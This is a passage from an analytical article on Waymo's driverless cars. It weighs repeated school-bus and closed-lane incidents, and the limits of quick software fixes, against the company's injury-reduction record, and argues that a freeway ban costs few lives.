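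A quick repair helps only if it removes the cause. The school-bus software of November 2025 corrected the mistaken priority, but cars kept passing buses, in at least one case because of a remote worker's answer. The June update dealt with work zones, but cars were in closed lanes again by October. Closures come in many layouts, so a repair based on 13 incidents may cover only the layouts that caused them. Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise shows the same difficulty.

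### Weighing the failures against the crash record

Waymo's main reply is that its cars prevent injuries. It stresses that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". When Waymo's safety board reviewed the school-bus fault, it also considered how often human drivers illegally pass buses.

The reply is strong on injuries, because about 840 fewer injury crashes is a large benefit and the IIHS study supports it with a different method. Critics who judge Waymo only by videos of its cars behaving strangely don't account for this reduction.

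It is weaker on closed lanes. Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that such incidents are safe. By the same reasoning as for deaths, the chance of a collision in each incident could be as high as about one in four. Eleven incidents in 40 days, after an update meant to prevent them, are also hard to call "isolated".

How much closed lanes affect Waymo's overall safety depends on how often entering one would kill someone, which nobody knows. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in 100 killed a worker or a passenger, they would cause about one death a year. Waymo's cars drove roughly 170 million miles in the year to June 2026. Average human drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance. If Waymo otherwise prevented 80% of those, the deaths in closed lanes would cancel more than half of the benefit. If only one entry in 1,000 were fatal,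 they would cancel about 6% of it.

The crash record also provides little evidence about freeway safety. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on city streets. Human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on most other roads, so a driverless car has less room to improve on them there.

The ban therefore probably causes few extra deaths, even if some passengers switch to human drivers. It also eliminates the danger to road workers, which the June software did not. Waymo's cars have three kinds of sensor, several large networks and a learned validation layer, but the remedy that worked immediately for closed freeway lanes was a short, easily understood rule to stay off the freeway.
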